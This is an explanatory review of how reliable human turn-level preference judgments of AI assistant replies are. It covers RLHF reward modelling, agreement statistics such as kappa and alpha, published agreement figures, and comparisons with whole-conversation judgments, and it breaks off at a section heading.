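# Whether humans can give reliable preference judgments on individual turns of a conversation

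## What is a turn-level preference judgment, and what would make it reliable?

A turn-level preference judgment is a person's assessment of a single reply by an AI system, given the conversation so far. A turn is one message by one speaker. The person may score one reply or choose between two candidate replies to the same message. Developers use these judgments to train AI assistants and to find out which of two models people prefer. They could instead ask for one rating of the whole conversation or record its outcome.

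Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her plan a long weekend on an island in November with her father, who will not fly. The assistant replies four times. Later, a third-party annotator (someone who took no part in the conversation) reads it turn by turn and sees each reply next to another that the system could have given.

| Turn | Reply the user received | Other candidate | Annotator's choice | Score for the received reply (1 to 5) |
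|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for dates and budget | Names five islands at once | Received reply | 4 |
| 2 | Proposes one island, by train and ferry | Proposes an island with a longer crossing | Received reply | 4 |
| 3 | Gives ferry times and states that the boat sails every day | Gives the same times and warns that winter sailings may differ | Received reply | 5 |
| 4 | Lists the steps for booking, plus a long packing list | Lists the steps for booking | Other candidate | 3 |

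The last two columns hold turn-level labels. The annotator also makes a conversation-level judgment, rating the whole conversation 3 out of 5 because the planning took longer than it should have. The travel site's log records that the user booked the trip. This is an outcome label, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Conversation-level judgments can be comparisons too. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, work with a single choice between two complete conversations that began from the same starting point. (Process supervision, which labels every intermediate step of a piece of reasoning, is a close relative of turn-level labelling and comes mostly from mathematics.)

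The labels differ a good deal in how specific they are. Four choices between candidates show which reply the annotator would have changed. With only the 3 out of 5 at the end, a developer has to work out from many conversations which turn lowered the rating, a problem known as credit assignment. The booking record is even easier to collect, but the trip might have been called off because the father caught a cold, and the assistant would then have been blamed for it.

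### From labels to a trained assistant

Developers usually use preference labels to improve an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. They first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data and use it to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a reply and returns one number. Finally, the assistant generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. No human needs to look at the individual replies after the second step, so the annotators' mistakes pass into the scores.

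Most preference data is turn-level. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which annotators see the conversation history and rank options for the assistant's next turn. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed this pattern for Nvidia in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their annotators read the earlier turns as context and compared two versions of the last reply only, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and three to five people judged each item independently.

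According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the final reply. When they collect one at every reply, the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply, so a poor choice at turn 2 changes what the judge sees at turns 3 and 4. Lambert also notes that the chosen reply only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

A choice between two replies is not yet a number, so developers need a rule that links choices to scores. Nearly always they use the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $A$ and $B$ for the two replies, and $r$ for the hidden score of a reply. The probability that a judge prefers $A$ is then

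$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

To fit the reward model, developers compute the probability that the current model assigns to each recorded choice. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss, which training reduces. At turn 3 of the island conversation, the annotator chose the confident reply. If the reward model scores that reply 1 higher than its rival, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that reply 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the reply's score relative to its rival's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points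 out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The result is a proxy learned from comparisons, with no absolute scale.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions about people: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number is enough to describe quality, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator gave which label. Real judges often violate these assumptions. The last one matters most here. Suppose half the annotators at turn 2 prefer the short crossing because they get seasick, and half prefer the longer one because they love boats. Bradley–Terry gives the two replies equal scores, just as it would if every annotator had found them equally good and chosen at random, so the fitted model doesn't show whether the annotators firmly disagreed or were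 indifferent.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much repeated judgments of the same thing agree, whether two people make them or one person makes them a week apart. Validity is how well a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, which here is what the user wants.

In the third turn, annotators could agree on a reply that is wrong for the user. Five annotators may well all pick the reply that states that the boat sails every day, because it is clear and answers the question, while the other one hedges. But if the ferry company runs no Sunday boat in winter, that reply leaves the user and her father on the quay on Sunday afternoon with no way home, even though all five annotators preferred it and the log recorded a successful booking. The warning in the other reply would have served her better, but probably only hindsight feedback, given after the trip, would have shown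 that.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. More generally, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that tight deadlines also push annotators towards superficial judgments, which may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

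The meaning of low agreement is less settled. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. This argument is convincing when there is a correct answer, such as whether a sentence is a question, but less so for preferences. James allows that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity or a diversity of views. The seasick annotators and the boat lovers are an example, since each label is valid for some people.

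One way to tell differences in taste from carelessness is to ask the same annotators again. If each annotator repeats her own choice and they still disagree with one another, they want different things. If their answers change from one week to the next, the labels are noise. Pooling all the labels into one reward model loses information in both cases, but the remedies differ, since more careful instructions won't remove differences in taste.

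### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges gave the same label. But judges sometimes agree by luck, and this happens more often when they have fewer options. Two people who pick at random between A and B will match half the time, or a third of the time if the interface adds a "tie" button. Luck also plays a larger part when one label is much more common than the others.

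Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $P_o$ be the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to her own habits, for instance calling nine replies in ten good, but paid no attention to the particular item. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the judges achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when judges agree less often than chance would predict.

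Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of replies, each picks A half the time, and they agree on 70 pairs. By chance, both would pick A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both would pick B on another 0.25, so $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Their agreement is therefore two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Under a Bradley–Terry model, if every pair had the same gap in quality, each annotator would be picking the better reply about 82% of the time.

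Now suppose two annotators mark 200 single replies as good or bad, and each says "good" 90% of the time. They agree on 170 replies, or 85%. That is higher than in the first case, but by chance alone both would say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the replies and "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so $P_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is this low because the annotators mostly disagree about which replies are bad. Both say "good" for 165 replies, but of the 20 that the first annotator calls bad, the second calls only 5 bad.

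Some statisticians consider this a defect of kappa, since two judges who agree 85% of the time seem reliable. Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable when one label dominates, is about 0.82 on the same 200 replies. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa, arguing that reliability implies an ability to tell the categories apart, and that two people who say "good" to nearly everything can agree very often without it. Their argument seems right for assistants, because developers most want to find the bad replies. Reports of agreement on thumbs-up data should therefore include the share of thumbs-up.

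Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item or judge. For plain choices, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0, and alpha is then very close to kappa, at 0.40 and 0.17 in the two cases above. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of judges, allows missing ratings, and can weight disagreements by size. With squared differences on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, while a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Weighted kappa does the same for two judges. Without such weighting, people using a scale like the one from −3 to +3 would look far less consistent than they are.

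Standards for acceptable agreement vary. Researchers in content analysis, the field that alpha comes from, have tended to ask for 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. The medical statisticians Landis and Koch were more lenient in 1977, calling 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of a threshold "little more than a black art". They also note that agreement is a poor predictor of how well a machine will learn from the labels. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but a model can learn systematic errors as readily as correct labels. A kappa of 0.4 may therefore be tolerable for training if the disagreements are random, while even labels with a kappa of 0.9 may be harmful if the annotators share a bias.

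The case for turn-level judgments therefore needs more than one measurement. Judges should agree about single turns, both with each other and with their own earlier answers, by a wide enough margin over chance. The turn labels together should reflect the whole conversation, including faults such as slow planning that no single reply shows. They should also reflect what the user wants, which in the island case was a boat home on Sunday.

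## How far do people agree about a single turn?

Published figures for agreement on single turns range from chance level to almost perfect, and the question judges are asked explains more of this variation than any other factor. People mostly agree on whether a reply breaks a stated rule. When asked which of two replies is better, two judges disagree on roughly a quarter to a third of pairs, which is still more agreement than chance would predict.

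### The main preference datasets

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers chose the better of two summaries of the same text, and two labellers made the same choice 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers whose choices trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group without giving them its screening test, and they agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't explain the agreement.

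Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers on which of two replies was more helpful and honest. About twenty crowdworkers supplied some 80% of the data. Anthropic had assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and had not checked whether they agreed with anyone. If chance agreement is 50%, 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and InstructGPT's 72.6% to 0.45.

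*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports agreement separately for first and second turns. Its 58 judges, mostly graduate students, compared replies from six models to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. On the first turn, two judges gave the same verdict 63% of the time, or 81% when the researchers excluded votes for a tie. On the second turn, the figures were 67% and 82%. Agreement was therefore no lower when judges had to consider an earlier exchange, though these conversations were only two turns long.

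Measured agreement depends heavily on whether ties are counted. Leaving them out removed about a third of the votes, the close calls on which people differ most, and raised chance agreement from a third to a half. The same people judging the same replies agreed 63% of the time with ties included (a kappa of about 0.45) and 81% of the time without them (about 0.62).

The judges in that study compared GPT-4 with models as weak as LLaMA-13B, and a wide gap in quality makes agreement easy. When GPT-4 acted as a judge, its agreement with the humans rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Current assistants are closer in quality, but the little evidence available doesn't show a large change in how much people agree about them. In *SHARD* (2026), which tests a safety-training method, three crowdworkers judged each of 50 pairs of replies, choosing the more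 helpful reply or calling a tie, and kappa was 0.48. All three gave different answers on only one pair, compared with about eleven expected from random clicking. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but the level of agreement is close to that among InstructGPT's labellers four years earlier.

Ties are common in recent work too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from AI systems, which are longer and more technical than most replies. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite sides only 10% of the time, so most of their disagreements seem to have been between a winner and a tie.

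Wang and colleagues recently reported a weighted kappa of 0.890 for Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, far higher than any of these figures. They recruited annotators carefully, requiring a degree or work experience for the technical subjects, but they also filtered the labels. They kept the three judgments that agreed most out of the three to five on each pair of replies, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. If five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, the published labels are +2, +2 and +1, which look nearly unanimous even though two of the five preferred the other reply.

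In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, quality control and the same selection of the three closest judgments raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went back to the unfiltered labels and found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four judges each. Filtered labels may well be better for training, but as a measure of how far people agree, 0.890 is misleading and the unfiltered figures are the ones to use.

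### The question matters most

The clearest demonstration comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), because the same two people answered several questions about the same material. PairPref tests whether an assistant uses what it remembers about a user at the right times. In one example, the assistant remembers that a user likes only single-origin coffee poured by hand, and the user, now at a market counter, wants advice on what to buy. The user's wristband holds enough credit for anything on offer in one version, and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

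The annotators judged whether the remembered preference should guide the answer in 400 such situations, and they agreed on all but three (kappa 0.985). They also marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable. They agreed on 87.7% of the replies (kappa 0.728), but marked exactly the same set in only 62% of the situations. That is about what you would expect, since four independent judgments that each match 87.7% of the time will all match 59% of the time. Kappa probably fell from 0.985 to 0.728 because the question changed, since the annotators and situations were the same. The 0.985 is a best case, because Lu and colleagues designed the situations in pairs so that the preference would fit one and not the other.

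Other studies fit the pattern, although they used different judges and statistics as well as different questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a reply committed one particular violation from a written list, and pairs of them agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated how well 900 replies supported the user's agency. Alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320, and two individual workers would probably have agreed less, because an average varies less than one person's ratings. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and made the same choice 56% of the time (alpha 0.118).

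Narrow questions produce agreement partly because whoever wrote the rule has already done some of the judging. This reduces validity, since two people can agree perfectly that a reply breaks a rule the user doesn't care about.

A broad question can produce a reassuring majority verdict even when raters hardly agree. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether assistants become more helpful when a user explains that an alarming request was harmless. A language model wrote the user's follow-up messages, so the researchers asked crowdworkers whether these sounded natural. Three people rated each of 421 user turns. By majority vote, 82.1% of the turns were natural, but agreement between raters was barely above chance (kappa = 0.057).

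A majority vote can look decisive even when the judges have almost no common view of which turns are unnatural. At least two of the three judges rated 82.1% of the turns "natural", and all three rated 2.6% "unnatural". Judges who never read the turns and chose "natural" at random 73% of the time would produce nearly the same results, 82% and 2%.

Kappa is near zero partly because the judges applied very different standards. One judge called 11.9% of the turns natural and another called all of them natural. The material also contributed, since the model was told to sound like a real user and may have produced few bad turns. Zheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine gradations, and only 14.2% of the disagreements were between "completely natural" and "not at all natural". But kappa stays near zero even after they merge the four grades into two. The 82% is still decent evidence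 that the messages were generally passable.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is even larger in PairPref. Its two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time that a request was natural and answerable, but kappa was −0.010 because they never rejected the same request. One rejected three and the other rejected six.

| Source | Question | Judges and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Should the remembered preference guide the answer? | 2 annotators, 400 situations | 99.3%, kappa 0.985 |
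| Lu and colleagues | Is this reply acceptable? | Same 2 annotators, 1,580 judgments | 87.7%, kappa 0.728 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the reply commit this violation? | 3 pairs of annotators, 90 comparisons | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Does this user turn sound natural? | 38 crowdworkers, 3 per turn, 421 turns | Kappa 0.057, alpha 0.069 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Which reply is better? | Screened labellers; unscreened labellers | 72.6%; 77.3% |
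| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Which reply is more helpful and honest? | Crowdworkers against researchers | About 63% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Which reply is better, or is it a tie? | 58 judges, mostly graduate students | Turn 1: 63%, or 81% without ties. Turn 2: 67%, or 82% |
| *SHARD* | Which reply is more helpful, or is it a tie? | 3 crowdworkers per pair, 50 pairs | Kappa 0.48 |
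| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Which reply is better, and by how much? | 4 annotators per pair, 10,000 pairs | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | How helpful is each reply, from 1 to 5? | 3 to 5 annotators per pair, 12,000 pairs | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues | Which reply is better, and by how much? | The 3 closest of 3 to 5 annotators, 40,476 pairs | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
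| *HumanAgencyBench* | How well does the reply support the user's agency? | 468 crowdworkers, 900 replies | Alpha 0.320, one against the average of the rest |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive? | Annotators who passed two attention checks | 56%, alpha 0.118 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Which research idea is better, or is it a tie? | Pairs of human annotators | 44% identical, 90% not opposed |

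### Does a finer grain lower agreement?

*Interaction Matters* (Gao, Roever and Lau, 2024) allows a rough test of whether people agree less when they judge smaller pieces of a conversation. Its data are 120 recorded half-hour conversations between Chinese speakers of English, which pairs of annotators labelled. They marked features of single words, such as pronouns that refer back to something, and features of utterances, such as the small noises a listener makes to show attention. They also scored each whole dialogue from 1 to 5 on its opening, closing, tone and handling of topics. Agreement was similar at all three levels, with an alpha of 0.63 for the word features, 0.64 for the utterance features and 0.65 for the dialogue scores.

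Agreement was therefore almost the same for small and large units, but the questions differed too. Spotting a pronoun is close to a matter of fact, while scoring how well two people handle a topic takes judgment, so the easier question may have offset any difficulty in labelling smaller units. Gao and colleagues also compared the utterance features word by word, so the 0.64 isn't strictly about utterances. Training probably helped as well, since the annotators had practised on six pilot dialogues and discussed their mistakes. We can safely conclude that people can label small pieces as consistently as large ones when they know exactly what to look for.

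The researchers later had annotators score 60 short excerpts of at most 12 turns. These scores correlated at 0.72 with the scores for the full dialogues, which suggests that a few minutes of a half-hour conversation are enough to estimate its overall score fairly well.

FED, a dataset from 2020, comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, because people rated overall quality for both single replies and whole dialogues. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) lists its agreement as 0.5 to 0.8 for turns and 0.7 to 0.8 for dialogues, depending on the quality being rated. That suggests people agree somewhat more about whole dialogues. But agreement in the turn-level datasets on the same list ranges from about 0.3, for ConTurE, to above 0.7, a much wider spread than the gap between FED's two levels.

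### Do people agree with themselves?

All these figures measure agreement between different people. Researchers seldom check whether one person gives the same answer twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does. Its participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both replies, but only one used remembered facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%.

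These judges were the users who had asked the question, so their inconsistency can't come from guessing what someone else wanted.

Participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. Of the 46 replies they had called much better, they preferred 34 again (73.9%). Of the 29 they had called only slightly better, they preferred 17 again (58.6%). One would expect a gap in this direction, but with so few comparisons from ten people, it could still be luck. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", and moving to it counted as a change. Since a slight preference is one step from the middle, some of the 12 slight preferences that changed may have become ties rather than reversals. Because of this result, the researchers kept only the "much better" choices, 291 pairs in all, for their reward model.

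People with the same taste can still disagree because each person's choices are inconsistent. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that everyone has the same taste and picks the reply they really like better 80% of the time. A person will then repeat their own choice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and two different people will agree with the same probability. That lies between the 63% agreement in Anthropic's data and the 77% among InstructGPT's unscreened labellers, so inconsistency alone could account for most of the disagreement in the early datasets. The comparison is loose, since the repeated pairs came from newer models and a particular kind of task, but 70% agreement doesn't prove that people want different things unless inconsistency has been ruled out.

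People are more consistent on some questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point, though this is a more lenient test than choosing the same side twice, and similarity isn't preference. Different annotators agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.688 for similarity of form and 0.445 for similarity of meaning. These annotators seem to have had fairly stable views that differed from one another's.

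### Error or taste?

The island conversation contains both kinds of disagreement. At turn 3, annotators who chose the confident reply would probably change their minds if they were told that no boat runs on winter Sundays. At turn 4, they disagree about whether a long packing list is welcome, which no fact about ferries will settle. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind noise and the second signal, and advises researchers to work out where their task falls between the two. This is hard for a question like "which reply is better?" because a single pair of replies can produce both.

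In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues make the best-known case that annotators disagree because their tastes differ. Setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, allowing more than one for each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one pair, for example, one reply about gold and silver necklaces had 356 words and the other had 53. Format was a cause in 20% and 32%, a request with several possible readings in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the replies in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes.

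Zhang and colleagues' percentages are good evidence of how the replies differed, but weaker evidence of why the annotators disagreed. Almost any two replies differ in length. An annotator who picked the shorter one may strongly prefer short replies, or she may have been nearly indifferent and would pick the longer one if asked again. The researchers collected no new judgments, so they couldn't tell which was the case.

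Better evidence for taste would show the same people repeatedly differing in the same way. *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) provides weak evidence of this. Three annotators each ranked three possible replies in 104 explanatory dialogues. Agreement among all three was 0.167, but two of them reached 0.42 with each other, and the study attributes the low overall figure to personal preferences about explanations. One careless annotator could have produced the same result. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the difficulty of an item, each annotator's general stance, and the tendency of particular annotators to agree or disagree with one another. Some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random slips would not produce. However, these annotators were labelling whether one sentence follows from another,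 not stating preferences between replies.

The argument that people disagree because of error, rather than taste, rests on how often they change their judgments when they look again. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization research, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. When judges in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4 and were shown its verdict, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. People don't usually abandon a real preference so quickly. But discussion can also raise agreement without correcting any mistakes, because it can persuade people to adopt a common standard or defer to whoever sounds surest.

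*VariErr NLI* (2024) avoids some of this difficulty. Annotators gave a reason with each label and later judged whether their own and each other's reasons were sound. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that annotators rejected on reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 when they removed labels that colleagues rejected. Removing labels that colleagues reject is almost certain to raise agreement, so the rise to 0.50 is more informative. The task was again sentence inference, where mistakes are easier to recognise than in a choice between two decent replies.

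The annotator may also have had no settled preference to express. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two AI replies and then justify the choice. On some trials, the justification page secretly swapped in the reply they had rejected. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many explained the merits of a reply they had turned down. Their ordinary choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. The missed swaps suggest that many of these choices reflected weak preferences, and that a written justification is poor evidence of a firm one. They don't prove that people would have chosen differently on another day, since someone can forget a text and still have consistent tastes.

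Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish genuine preferences from answers given without any opinion, preferences that people construct on the spot, and artifacts of how the question was asked. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and expect the most trouble with questions about values.

Their account also complicates the idea that asking annotators the same question again will separate taste from carelessness. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they will repeat their choices and still disagree, even if they would want the same reply for themselves. A clearer question would fix this, and training separate assistants for the two annotators would be a mistake.

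Ghafouri and colleagues also show that inconsistency doesn't always average out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The shift in ratings suggests that the inconsistent annotators had leaned in one direction. The flipped verdicts are weaker evidence of this, because removing any group of annotators will flip some close votes.

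None of these studies cleanly separates error from taste, which would require many people to judge the same pairs of replies twice. Most plausibly, wavering accounts for much of the disagreement over close pairs, while differences in taste show most clearly where people feel strongly. Annotators strongly preferred opposite replies in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Some of those clashes must have occurred because one annotator caught a mistake that another missed, so strong differences in taste among these annotators affected a smaller share of pairs.

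## How do judgments of turns compare with judgments of whole conversations?

People agree with each other about as much on single turns as on whole conversations, so developers have little reason to prefer one kind of judgment based on agreement alone. In practice, it matters more whether the judgments show which of two models is better, and how much they cost.

Two research groups compared judgments of turns with judgments of whole conversations in 2022, both using chatbots much weaker than today's assistants. One found that choosing between replies turn by turn was by far the best way to identify a model that produced nonsense, but no better than chance at separating two similar models. The other found that scores for single turns distinguished between chatbots more often than scores for whole conversations did, but cost seven times as much to collect when annotators scored eight qualities.

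### Five methods, four chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five ways of comparing chatbots built for small talk. They compared their main model, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot, with three others: a version that could give shorter replies, a version with 90 million parameters, and a full-sized model trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on conversations. The Reddit model's replies generally made less sense in context. The researchers expected the main model to win every comparison, so they counted a method as more sensitive if it gave that model a higher win rate.

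In the turn-by-turn method, a crowdworker played a character and chatted with what looked like one partner. After each of her messages, she saw two replies, one from each model, in random order. She chose the one she would prefer in a long conversation and explained why. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, which continued until each side had spoken six times.

For whole conversations, workers read two finished chats, one from each model, and chose the partner they would rather talk to at length. The chats were either between a worker and a model or between a model and itself. The last two methods used the same screen. A worker chatted with one model, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and gave the model scores from 1 to 5 at the end. To get win rates from these ratings, the researchers drew ratings of two models at random and counted how often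 the main model's was higher.

| Method | Win rate against the short-reply version | Against the small model | Against the Reddit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between two human–bot conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between two bot–bot conversations | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Yes/no marks on each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score at the end of the conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

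These are the results for preference. Workers also judged which partner sounded more human and which was more interesting.

Turn-by-turn choice did best, by a wide margin, in the comparison with the Reddit model. The gap was wider still when workers judged which partner sounded more human, at 93% against 54%. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone who has just said something and is waiting for an answer, but easier to miss when reading two transcripts. Words such as "follows" and "contradicts" were typical of the workers' written reasons, which fits this explanation.

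The 93% partly reflects how the researchers counted. They ignored the first reply and awarded each conversation to the model that won more of the remaining five choices, a rule they call winner-takes-all, so a 3–2 split counts as much as a 5–0 split. The main model won 82% of the individual choices, which is still well above 70%. If the choices were independent, a model with that share would win at least three of five 96% of the time, so the voting rule alone can account for the rise from 82% to 93%.

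The main model won only 52% of the individual choices against the small model, so voting had almost no lead to amplify. It won 49% of the conversations by vote and 60% by end-of-conversation scores. Smith and colleagues tentatively conclude that whole-conversation methods suit subtle differences. The evidence is thin, because a typical turn-by-turn result rests on about 38 conversations. With so few, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about eight points, and the gap between 49% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

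The researchers also chose their counting rules, including which early replies to ignore, because those rules separated the models best. The main model had won only 26% of the opening choices against the small one, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often, so ignoring the first reply helped it a good deal. A developer who doesn't yet know which model is better can't choose the rules this way.

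On average, turn-by-turn choice took 5.73 hours for each pair of models and each question, and comparing whole conversations took 6.03 hours. Rating one model at a time took 4.39 hours per model, which covered all three questions and produced both the marks on replies and the final scores. For three pairs and three questions, the totals are about 52 hours for turn-by-turn choices, 54 hours for whole-conversation choices, and 18 hours for single-model ratings. These are the hours the researchers paid for, and the hours needed for a statistically significant result varied between pairs of models in roughly the same pattern as the win rates.

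Single-model ratings are cheaper, but they drifted from day to day, perhaps depending on who was working. Smith and colleagues had to test all four models at the same time to keep the ratings comparable. Someone using this method can't safely compare this month's scores with last month's.

Winner-takes-all voting also made the results less stable. When the researchers split the data into blocks of 45 minutes' work, the main model's share of individual choices had a standard deviation of 8 to 11 percentage points across blocks. For its share of conversations won, the standard deviation was 13 to 24 points, because voting reduces five choices to one result. The researchers used individual choices to estimate the time needed, but five choices by one worker in one conversation are not five independent pieces of evidence.

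### Both replies need the same history

Two replies can be compared fairly only if they answer the same message after the same conversation. Suppose two assistants each plan the island trip with a different user. One asks for dates and a budget, and the other lists five islands. By the third turn, one user wants ferry times and the other wants to know which island has a swimming pool. The assistants' third replies answer different questions, so it makes little sense to ask which is better.

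Annotators can't compare the logs of two assistants turn by turn, because the replies in each log respond to different conversation histories. They can score each logged reply by itself or compare the conversations as wholes. To compare individual replies, a developer has to generate a second reply to the same history, and even then the user's next message in the log responds only to the logged reply.

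The live method that Smith and colleagues used avoids this problem by having both models answer and keeping the preferred reply. But the conversation history then mixes replies from both models. In the comparison with the Reddit model, about four in five of the kept replies came from the main model, so the Reddit model usually had a fairly sensible conversation to continue and seldom had to build on its own mistakes. On its own, it might have contradicted itself or gone in circles, and turn-by-turn choice would show little of that.

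Another solution is to write the history in advance. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional scriptwriters to write conversations of about eleven turns, on subjects such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. The researchers cut each conversation at every turn and had models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, write the next turn. Five people compared each model's reply with the scriptwriter's, rating how similar the two were in content and style and saying whether the model's reply was a reasonable continuation. The researchers collected these judgments for about 30,700 replies.

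With scripted conversation histories, every model is tested on the same histories, and new models can be added later. But the script doesn't change in response to a model's replies. If a model doesn't ask about the budget, the next turn's history still shows the scripted assistant asking about it, so the omission has no consequences. Also, the reply most like a human's isn't necessarily the one people prefer.

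In pilot studies for this dataset, annotators struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so Subasic and colleagues switched to a yes-or-no question. Comparing two replies side by side doesn't help much when a reply either has the quality being judged or lacks it.

### Four hundred conversations, judged four ways

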